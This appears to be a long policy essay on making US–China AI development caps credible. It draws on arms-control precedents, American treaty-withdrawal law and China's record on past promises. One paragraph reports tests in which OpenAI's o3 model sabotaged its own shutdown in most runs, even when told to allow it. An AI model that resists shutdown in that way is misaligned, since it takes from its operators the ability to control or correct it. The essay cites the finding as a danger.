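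The earlier case comes from the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. States without nuclear weapons were to promise never to get them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil nuclear plants. West Germany and Japan, among others, worried that inspectors would burden their industries and might learn trade secrets, while their American competitors would face no inspections. On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with "direct national security significance".

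The agreement that followed took effect in 1980. It let the United States choose which plants to list as eligible for inspection and remove plants from the list later. In 2009 the United States also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States adopted the standard text but added a national security exclusion for activities, locations and information.

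The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but the IAEA has inspected only a few at a time. In recent years the only site under regular inspection was a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. The agency had little money to spare and little reason to look for a secret weapons programme in a country that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

The exception seems to have done Washington little harm. West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, although the offer was only one of several reasons. They mainly wanted to avoid a commercial disadvantage and to see America accept the principle, and America's eligibility for inspection was enough for that. It would not be enough for an AI limit, because Beijing would want to know what was happening inside American data centres. China has reason to know how little such an offer can involve, since its own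 voluntary safeguards agreement took effect in 1989.

The second case is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state may protect its secrets, for instance by covering equipment, but it has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection.

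The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. American rules also forbid sending samples collected there to a foreign laboratory, so other governments would have to accept an analysis done in the United States.

The harm from these exceptions is harder to judge. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 with international inspectors watching, so the exceptions did not weaken its main duty. But they left it in a weaker position to demand an inspection of Russia or Iran. Critics such as the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker also warned that other countries would copy the exceptions.

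| Test | Nuclear safeguards in the United States | Chemical weapons inspections in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Partly, with a national security exclusion | Yes in the convention, but American law adds exceptions |
| Same inspection | No, only a few eligible sites | Partly, because a president may refuse and samples stay in the country |
| Same consequences | No, because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons | Formally yes, though a Security Council veto protects five members |
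| Same difficulty of exit | No, Washington can take plants off its list | Yes, any member may leave on 90 days' notice |

The last two rows look different for a deal between the United States and China alone. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so they would be equally safe from punishment there. The formal exit terms could easily be identical too, but American presidents have left several treaties, so Beijing would consider that record as well as the notice period.

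A simple way to judge an exception is to imagine giving it to the other side. If an AI agreement let an American president refuse any inspection on security grounds, it would presumably let Xi do the same. If Washington would no longer trust the agreement after China refused access to a large data centre, the exception isn't worth having, however useful it might be at home.

### Equal words and unequal effects

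American export controls on advanced chips fail all four tests. There is no shared text, the restrictions apply only to China, and Washington can tighten or relax them by itself. They may slow a rival, but they can't reassure it. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, judge that the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up while pushing Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, adds that the controls strengthened Beijing's resolve to become self-sufficient.

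An identical cap for both countries would be equal in wording but could still favour one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American training runs use 10 units of compute and the largest Chinese runs use 4. Four rules could each apply the same words to both countries and have very different results.

| Rule for both countries | Largest American run | Largest Chinese run | Result |
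|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 10 units | 10 | Up to 10 | China may catch up |
| No run larger than your own largest so far | 10 | 4 | The American lead is frozen |
| Runs may grow by 50 per cent a year | 15 after a year | 6 after a year | The ratio stays the same but the gap grows from 6 to 9 |
| No run above 4 units | 4 | 4 | America gives up its lead in run size |

Freezing the American lead would avoid the sudden power shift that makes agreements collapse, but Beijing would have to accept permanent second place. Japan agreed to something similar in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

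The rule that lets China rise to 10 units would be easier for Beijing to accept, but at first it would restrain only the United States. It also wouldn't make the two countries equal, because the one with more chips could carry out more runs, test more ideas and operate more copies of the finished models. If the export controls stayed in place, China might never be able to reach the cap. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist that any talks about a cap also cover chips.

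Some proposals try to solve this by having Washington accept every restraint it asks of Beijing. China Books Review's *Before parity* appeared shortly before the May 2026 summit, when Anthropic had just given selected organisations access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It proposed a pause whenever a new model crosses a defined capability threshold, to give defenders time to catch up. America would observe this pause while it was ahead, and Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model took the lead.

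The commitment would be worded the same for both countries, but the United States would have to act at once and China perhaps years later. Beijing would be promising to restrain itself after it had become stronger. In Powell's model, a rising state can't make that kind of promise credibly. The proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a violator. It also anticipates tighter American chip controls, and it would offer selected Chinese firms only supervised access to Mythos while allied institutions faced fewer restrictions. Beijing could reasonably see the package as a restraint on China accompanied by a symbolic American gesture. Washington could ask China for a smaller step that it could take now, such as pausing before it releases its strongest models.

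### The case against any restraint

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose binding limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that identical rules would never bind the two countries equally, because American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and as they say the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms.

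Dodge and Hochberg could have used a stronger example, the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme to an enormous size. The convention had no inspections, so the episode is good evidence against relying on unchecked promises but weaker evidence against relying on promises that inspectors can check. Dodge and Hochberg also overstate how tightly American law binds Washington, because the 1998 chemical weapons law allowed the president to refuse inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not permit.

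They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind, and that a cap would slow the leader while China tried to speed up. This is a fair objection to a cap set at the present American level, but a much weaker one to a rule that holds both countries where they are. China, however, would have reason to refuse that rule.

They also argue that nobody could check a limit. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector in the building couldn't tell the difference. They say that chips, model weights, engineers and electricity can't usefully be inspected or capped. Brundage and Werner, writing more than a year earlier, thought that the two governments could probably verify commitments by tracking the use of computing power. The two pairs are partly discussing different things. Inspectors would struggle to tell what a model had been asked to do, but a very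 large training run would be easier to detect because it needs a great many chips in one place or closely linked together.

Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy depends on controlling some of the same inputs. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise as broadly as possible, though they admit that present controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Their position is consistent, because Washington can police its own exporters more easily than it can count chips in China. But if governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could use some of the same records to check a cap.

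The two pairs are closer on how long the controls can last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think strict enforcement could keep it closer to ten. Brundage and Werner say the controls only delay China from getting very powerful AI. Dodge and Hochberg would use the time to go "as quickly as possible", while Brundage and Werner would use it to reassure Beijing that America doesn't mean to destabilise its government, since a leadership that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety or move against Taiwan.

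Going fast does not reduce the dangers from a country's own AI systems. Dodge and Hochberg describe one such danger in a section they say Claude largely wrote. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to stop the most capable AI from spreading, but an American model that resisted its operators would be dangerous whether or not China had a copy.

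Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is still a good reason for Washington to make its restraint conditional. A statute that capped American developers whatever China did would be the most generous form of self-binding, but it would leave the United States badly exposed if China cheated. A cap that lapsed in America whenever inspectors lost access to Chinese data centres would reassure Beijing less, because Washington might invent a dispute over access as an excuse to leave. But a president who thought their argument was partly right could sign it.

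## Choosing a form in American law that outlasts a president

A president could sign a conditional cap on AI development, and the next president could drop it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring American developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That rule only required reports, but a cap imposed by executive order could have ended just as quickly.

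### Five forms

Washington can put a limit into any of five legal forms, listed here from the loosest to the firmest.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it, and how fast | Would a court intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement or other political commitment | The president | Any president, at once | No |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any president, after any notice it requires | Very unlikely |
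| Agreement approved by both houses | The president and a majority of each house | Probably the president alone, after any notice it requires | Unlikely, unless Congress has restricted exit |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, often after six or twelve months | Courts have declined so far |
| Statute | A majority of each house and the president, or two-thirds of each house over his veto | Only Congress, by passing another statute | Yes, if someone with a concrete injury sues |

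A sole executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president makes it on his own authority. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea took this form, and an AI incident channel could too. Both agreements have outlasted many presidents, mostly because no president wanted to end them.

A cap would be harder to fit into this form. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) notes that a 1961 law forbids the executive to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with Congress's approval. A cap on the Pentagon's own models would probably fall under that law. A cap on commercial training runs might not, but the president would still need an existing statute that let him give orders to the companies.

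Approval by both houses of Congress is usually easier to get than approval by two-thirds of the Senate. Congress used it in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. But it may not make an agreement any harder to leave. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that the president could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses had approved, without new legislation. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the department's lawyers pointed out that Congress had put no limits on his authority to withdraw.

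A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator attends, and a single president can end it. It also might not bind American companies on its own. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty that capped training runs would therefore probably need a statute as well.

### Who may take the country out of a treaty

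The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In the nineteenth century presidents usually acted with Congress to leave treaties, as in 1846, when Congress authorised the president to end an agreement with Britain over Oregon. William McKinley's administration ended part of a commercial treaty with Switzerland by itself in 1899, and ending treaties without Congress became the normal practice during the twentieth century.

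The main court case began after President Jimmy Carter announced in December 1978 that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress had asked him to consult it first, but the request was not binding. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed Congress's consent, but an appeals court ruled that he did not need it in this case.

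In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called it a political question, meaning one that the president and Congress must settle between themselves. Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the dispute was not ready for a court because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. He wrote that if Congress did so, the Court would have a duty to decide the dispute.

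Beijing thus saw a president end a defence treaty by himself, in a policy change it wanted. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons. Beijing has since seen that act stay in force for forty-seven years, despite its objections.

Congress tried a firmer constraint on withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let 34 countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A law of December 2019 required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required. On 22 May 2020 the secretaries of state and defence told Congress that Trump would not wait the 120 days.

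The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the president didn't have to observe the notice period Congress required. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) explains why. The office reasoned that the president carries out the country's laws and treaties and alone speaks for it abroad, and that using a treaty's exit clause is part of both jobs, so Congress may not delay him. Earlier administrations had claimed that a president could leave a treaty without Congress's permission. The new claim was that he could leave even if Congress had passed a law to restrain him.

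Executive officials normally treat such opinions as binding, but courts don't have to. Some members of Congress protested, and Congress took no formal action.

Congress made a stronger attempt in 2023, when it prohibited any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also barred the use of federal money for a withdrawal without that approval. The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first statute to forbid a president from leaving a treaty on his own.

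If a president defied the law, a court would have the clear conflict that Powell found missing in 1979. Since then, the Supreme Court has issued rulings that either side could cite. In 2012 it let a dispute over how passports should describe Jerusalem proceed because the executive was refusing to obey a statute. In 2015 it ruled for the president in the same dispute because only the president may recognise foreign governments, but it rejected a much broader claim of exclusive power over foreign affairs.

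Someone would also have to be entitled to sue. Courts require a concrete injury that belongs to the person suing, and they have usually dismissed suits by individual members of Congress who say a president bypassed them. A suit authorised by the full House or Senate might do better.

Even a victory in court might not save NATO, which Trump said in April 2026 he was "absolutely" considering leaving. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), argues that the legal answer is in important ways irrelevant, because NATO works only if people believe its members will fight. A judge could perhaps stop a president from leaving NATO, but would be very unlikely to order him to defend Estonia. An AI cap is easier to enforce in this respect because it mostly requires companies not to do something, and judges routinely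 issue that kind of order.

### The record of exits

These are the main American exits since 2001, with some that are still under way.

| Commitment | Form | Notice given | Exit took effect | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | George W. Bush |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | None | Announced 8 May 2018 | Trump |
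| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Trump |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Trump |
| Paris climate agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Trump |
| Paris climate agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Trump |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Membership authorised by both houses | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Trump |
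| UNESCO, the UN cultural agency | Membership authorised by both houses | July 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | Trump |
| UN climate convention | Treaty | Exit announced 7 January 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | Trump |

Congress did not vote to approve any of these exits beforehand. Thirty-one members sued over the exit from the missile treaty, and a judge dismissed the case.

Presidents observed the notice periods in the agreements but were less careful about conditions set by Congress. Trump ignored the 120-day requirement Congress had set for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. When Congress authorised membership of the WHO in 1948, it required a year's notice and full payment of that year's dues before the United States could leave. The Trump administration gave the notice but left with dues unpaid.

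A president can usually rejoin an agreement as easily as his predecessor left it, as Biden did with the Paris agreement in 2021. Terrell (2026), in *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent*, supports legislation that would prevent this for the WHO by barring later administrations from restoring American membership.

Some agreements also end without anyone withdrawing. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

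### How Congress stopped nuclear tests

Congress has sometimes restrained a president on a central question of national security. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and the George H. W. Bush administration wanted to continue testing. Congress stopped it, as *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* (Kimball, 2024) describes.

The pressure to stop nuclear testing began in the Soviet Union. In 1989 a Soviet test in Kazakhstan released radioactivity into the air, and the protests that followed forced the government to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for that year. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt and invited the United States to do the same. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill for a matching pause, and it gained support after France stopped testing in April 1992.

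The administration objected strongly in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, calling underground testing essential to a credible deterrent. Senator Jim Exon, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, then proposed a compromise. Testing would stop for nine months. The government could then carry out at most 15 more tests, for limited purposes, until 30 September 1996, and none after that unless another country tested.

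Congress put the section on nuclear testing into a spending act that Bush had other reasons to sign. The act also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, and a presidential election was a month away. Bush couldn't veto one section and keep the rest, so he signed the act on 2 October 1992. In his signing statement, he praised the collider money and called the testing section "highly objectionable". He promised to get the section repealed the following year, but he lost the election.

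The statute still left Bill Clinton free to resume testing in 1993. His officials considered doing so, as well as a test ban that would have permitted explosions below one kiloton. *The Washington Post* revealed the plan that April, and leaders in Congress were furious. In July Clinton extended the pause over the objections of the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When China tested a weapon that October, he ordered preparations for a possible return to testing, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), but he never ordered a test.

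In 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. By then the ban on testing in American law had also ended. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* lifts the ban once "a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after September 1996, and India did that in May 1998. Yet the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992.

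By 2024, keeping the promise not to test was in Washington's own interest. During the pause in testing, the government had developed another way to maintain its weapons, using computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) reports that the head of the agency responsible said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, adds that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has carried out far more tests and has better computers.

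That interest may not be enough to stop a president. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that the Department of Energy does that work, not the Department of War. Later statements by senior officials did not clear up the confusion. In December 2025 the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what policy, if any, would change. It estimated that resuming testing would take 24 to 36 months.

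In 2026 the government was still working on alternatives to explosive tests. In September, the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that China is one of the countries the agency has in mind. The government was also pressing for American and Chinese visits to each other's nuclear sites, Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The worldwide halt to nuclear explosive testing survives, but the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) warns against taking it for granted.

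The episode is encouraging for an AI limit, but the two cases differ. Only the American government tested American nuclear weapons, using money from Congress, and by 1992 it tested them at a single site. Private companies train most frontier AI models with their own money, so Congress would have to regulate them directly.

The clause that released the United States would also need better drafting. The pause was mainly a response to Moscow, but a test by India ended the legal prohibition. If Congress copied the wording, a large training run in a third country could free American developers from a cap that China was still observing. An AI statute should name China, specify what evidence of a violation is enough, and restore the cap if China returns to compliance.

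### Chip sales without a statute in the way

Chip exports show how a president acts when Congress leaves the choice to him. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive wide discretion over what American companies may sell abroad. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, though the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier controls. In May the administration cancelled Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports two days before companies had to comply.

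*A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the limits on chip exports then changed. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, having first asked for 20 per cent. In December he approved sales of the more capable H200 chip in return for 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began to judge them case by case. It tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen summit.

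None of this needed a vote. The revenue deal faced legal objections, because the 2018 act prohibits fees for export licences and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. But the companies that had agreed to pay wanted the sales, so they had little reason to sue.

If Washington used licensing policy alone to offer access to chips in return for a cap, a president could quickly withdraw the offer. Bauerle Danzman argues that commitments made through formal rules are harder to trade away in negotiations, but her evidence also shows how a formal rule can weaken. The ban on Chinese software and hardware in connected cars is still in force, but the administration pushed out the head of the office responsible for it, and other key staff left or moved.

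### The firmest package

The strongest American commitment would combine a treaty with a statute and rely mainly on the statute. The statute would prohibit any company or government agency in the United States from carrying out a training run above the agreed limit, whether or not the treaty remained in force. If a president withdrew from the treaty, American developers would still have to obey the limit, and only Congress could change that. This largely avoids the unsettled question of who may end a treaty, because nobody seriously claims that a president can repeal a statute.

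The treaty would add China's matching obligation and a reason for each government to admit the other's inspectors. The Senate could also consent on the condition that a vote be held before any withdrawal. The appeals court in the Goldwater case expressly left open whether the Senate can impose such a condition. The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning implies that it cannot, so Beijing shouldn't rely heavily on one.

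The statute could keep the cap conditional by letting the president suspend it for 60 days if inspectors lost access to Chinese data centres. The cap would then return unless Congress voted to extend the suspension. Sixty days would give a president with good evidence time to put it before Congress, but if the president had invented the dispute, it would probably be too short for anyone to plan and finish a very large training run.

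The NATO Shield Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, applies a similar idea to NATO. Under the bill, any move to withdraw would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also prohibit spending on an unapproved withdrawal and speed up court review (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*).

Funding bans are useful against the government's own projects. Officials may spend only money that Congress has provided, and those who knowingly break that rule can face criminal charges. So Congress could refuse to fund any military or intelligence training run above the cap. A ban on spending money to leave the treaty is weaker, because sending a withdrawal letter costs almost nothing.

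The package also needs someone other than the president to enforce it. In January 2025 a law took effect that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the law, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that instruction during the year. The law gave enforcement to the attorney general, so companies that wanted it enforced had no simple way to compel this.

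An AI statute could let private parties sue a developer that exceeded the cap. Congress can't give this right to everybody, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. The best plaintiffs would probably be rival developers that had obeyed the cap and lost customers to one that hadn't, since they would have money, expertise and a strong motive. Congress could also borrow from the False Claims Act, which lets insiders who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Some judges, however, doubt that the Constitution allows such suits.

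These suits would not protect the cap if every large developer wanted it gone, because no one would sue. They would also do little about a secret government project. Beijing should watch for other signs of failure, such as a generous security waiver, an enforcement office without staff, or a signing statement in which the president reserves the right to ignore part of the law. Trump issued such a statement when he signed the Open Skies provision, and he disregarded the provision five months later.

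### What one Congress can't promise

The most ambitious American bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

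If the bill passed, a later president could not revoke the ban on his first day, the way Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. But an act of Congress cannot bind China, so restraining Chinese developers would require a separate agreement. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

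Congress could also repeal any such law. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1810 that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". If an AI statute required a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later Congress could still repeal the whole statute, including that clause, by an ordinary majority. A treaty doesn't solve the problem, since American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it. As early as 1798, Congress declared that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States.

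The spending act that restricted nuclear tests also funded a collider, which Bush praised when he signed the act. The collider supported thousands of jobs and had the backing of Texas's representatives, but a new Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. The same Congress did not change the testing limits.

Repeal is still harder than a presidential signature. It needs the approval of both houses and normally the president, and opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters. The debate would also be public, so Beijing would probably have some warning. That warning could be short, because Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. It authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a credible report that China was close to a decisive advantage might lead it to act as quickly.

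## Judging what can hold Beijing to a promise

An election or a vote in Congress can undo an American promise. China has no opposition party that could undo one this way, but it also has no independent court or legislature that could make its leaders keep their word. To judge whether Beijing would keep to an AI limit, Washington therefore has to look at how the Communist Party's leaders have treated earlier promises that became inconvenient.

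### How China makes and leaves agreements

China's constitution is clearer than America's about who can end a treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates agreements with other governments. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify important agreements and whether to withdraw from them. On paper, Xi can't take China out of a treaty by himself.

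In practice the party decides. A 2023 law puts foreign relations under the party's central leadership, and the full legislature has never voted down a bill. Its Standing Committee fell one vote short of passing a change to the highway law in 1999, but passed it six months later. Courts apply treaties mainly in commercial cases, and in 2017 the head of the Supreme People's Court told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

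Recent history suggests that China's leadership can reverse course whenever it likes. Xi defended his strict COVID controls at a party congress in October 2022, but his government dropped most of them within two months. Rules that restrain the leader himself can also be removed. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency.

The opposite conclusion is that a long-serving leader's promises are more reliable than an elected rival's. Xi has led China since 2012 and has dealt with Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again. A leader who expects to be in office for years has more to lose from a reputation for cheating, which means a higher *d* in the quarterly game. Xi also doesn't face an election that could replace him with someone who campaigned against the deal.

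Both conclusions can be right. American policy is most likely to change on a date known in advance, while Chinese policy could change on any day but often stays the same for years. The greatest uncertainty in China is the succession. Xi, who is 73, has named no successor, and a ten-year cap signed now would run until he was 83.

### Six promises

In January 2020 China signed the Phase One trade deal, which ended a round of tariff increases with the first Trump administration. It promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at its 2017 rate. Anyone could track its purchases in monthly trade statistics. China met 60 per cent of its commitment on goods and about 57 per cent once services are included, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

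The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts China's total purchase commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought about $318 billion. Matching its 2017 purchases in each of the two years would have come to about $335 billion, so China bought none of the promised increase.

China had some excuse for missing its Phase One purchase targets. The US-China Business Council's *Reviewing China's Phase One Purchases in 2020* (2021) puts them at 60 per cent above 2017 levels for farm goods, 49 per cent for manufactured goods and 242 per cent for energy. Then the pandemic hit. China was also trying to rely less on American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

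Quick detection of China's shortfall under the Phase One deal achieved little because Washington did not act on it. Trade data showed very early in 2020 that China was falling behind on its purchases, as The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022) points out, yet neither country imposed new tariffs that year or the next. The deal allowed either side to retaliate if talks did not settle a dispute within 90 days. Washington opened its investigation in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, and Baker Botts' *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025) notes that the announcement did not mention the deal's dispute procedure.

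China has been more selective about its purchase pledges in 2026. *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that by September China had bought nearly half of the 25 million tons of soybeans that, according to the White House, it had pledged to buy each year. By mid-November it was close to the soybean target but unlikely to meet a broader pledge on farm goods (Good, 2026, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*). Beijing said further purchases would depend on tariff cuts that the two sides had agreed in September but not yet made.

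The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft was much harder to check. Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its own companies. The pledge had no inspectors, but private security firms counted break-ins. One of them, FireEye, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interests. Their intrusions fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016.

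Much of that fall came before the pledge, starting around mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was now well outside the agreement. The trade war had started by then, so nobody can tell whether the pledge would have lasted longer in a calmer period.

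The World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001, has panels that rule on whether members have broken trade rules. Zhou finds in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* that China has an impressive record of carrying out rulings against it. But by 2018 the United States had brought two complaints that China had failed to implement rulings, over duties on electrical steel and chicken, and had largely won both. A Chinese vice-minister nonetheless called the record flawless that year and said that no member had ever sued China for failing to implement a ruling (CGTN, *China's implementation of WTO rulings 'flawless'*, 2018).

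*Paper Compliance* (Webster 2013) warns that a change in Chinese law doesn't guarantee a change in practice. In 2012, for example, a WTO panel ruled against China's treatment of foreign payment-card companies, but American Express didn't receive a licence to process domestic payments until 2020, and it had to work through a joint venture.

Zhou also points out that WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so a government can break a rule, lose the case and then comply without compensating anyone for the harm done in the meantime. China's illegal duties on electrical steel lasted from 2010 to 2015 and hurt some steelmakers. A breach of an AI limit could do more damage, because five years of illegal training runs could decide the race that the limit was meant to prevent.

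The nuclear test moratorium has lasted longest of the promises that required China to give something up. China carried out its last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996 and began the moratorium the next day. It has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it. A worldwide network of sensors has confirmed no Chinese nuclear explosion since the moratorium began. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, which Beijing denied. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a weapons test on the alleged date, although a very small explosion could go undetected.

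China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It has received hundreds of routine inspections, many at commercial chemical plants, so Chinese companies have some experience admitting international inspectors. The State Department has questioned whether China's declarations are complete and raised concerns about military research on toxins and drug-like agents, but no inspector has publicly established a violation.

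The clearest breach concerns Hong Kong. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy and an unchanged way of life for 50 years from 1997. Britain reports on compliance every six months, but the treaty has no court or arbitrator. Beijing left much of Hong Kong's system alone for two decades, though disputes over elections began early. After mass protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. It then cut the share of directly elected legislators from half to less than a quarter (20 of 90). In 2021 Britain declared China to be in continuing breach of the treaty.

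Beijing says that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that the Sino-British Joint Declaration gives Britain no right to supervise it. The shift in power between the two countries probably mattered too, as China's economy went from smaller than Britain's in 1997 to more than five times as large by 2020. Britain offered many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, but it could do little to make China change course.

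### What separates the kept promises from the broken ones

| Promise | Would others see a breach? | What did keeping it cost Beijing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One purchases | Yes, within months | A great deal of money and flexibility | About 60 per cent met |
| No commercial cyber theft | Partly, and often late | A useful source of technology | Less theft for a few years, then more |
| Obeying WTO rulings | Usually | Often little | Mostly kept, sometimes late or only on paper |
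| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes, except for very small tests | Some weapons development | No confirmed breach |
| Chemical weapons ban | Partly | Probably little | No established breach |
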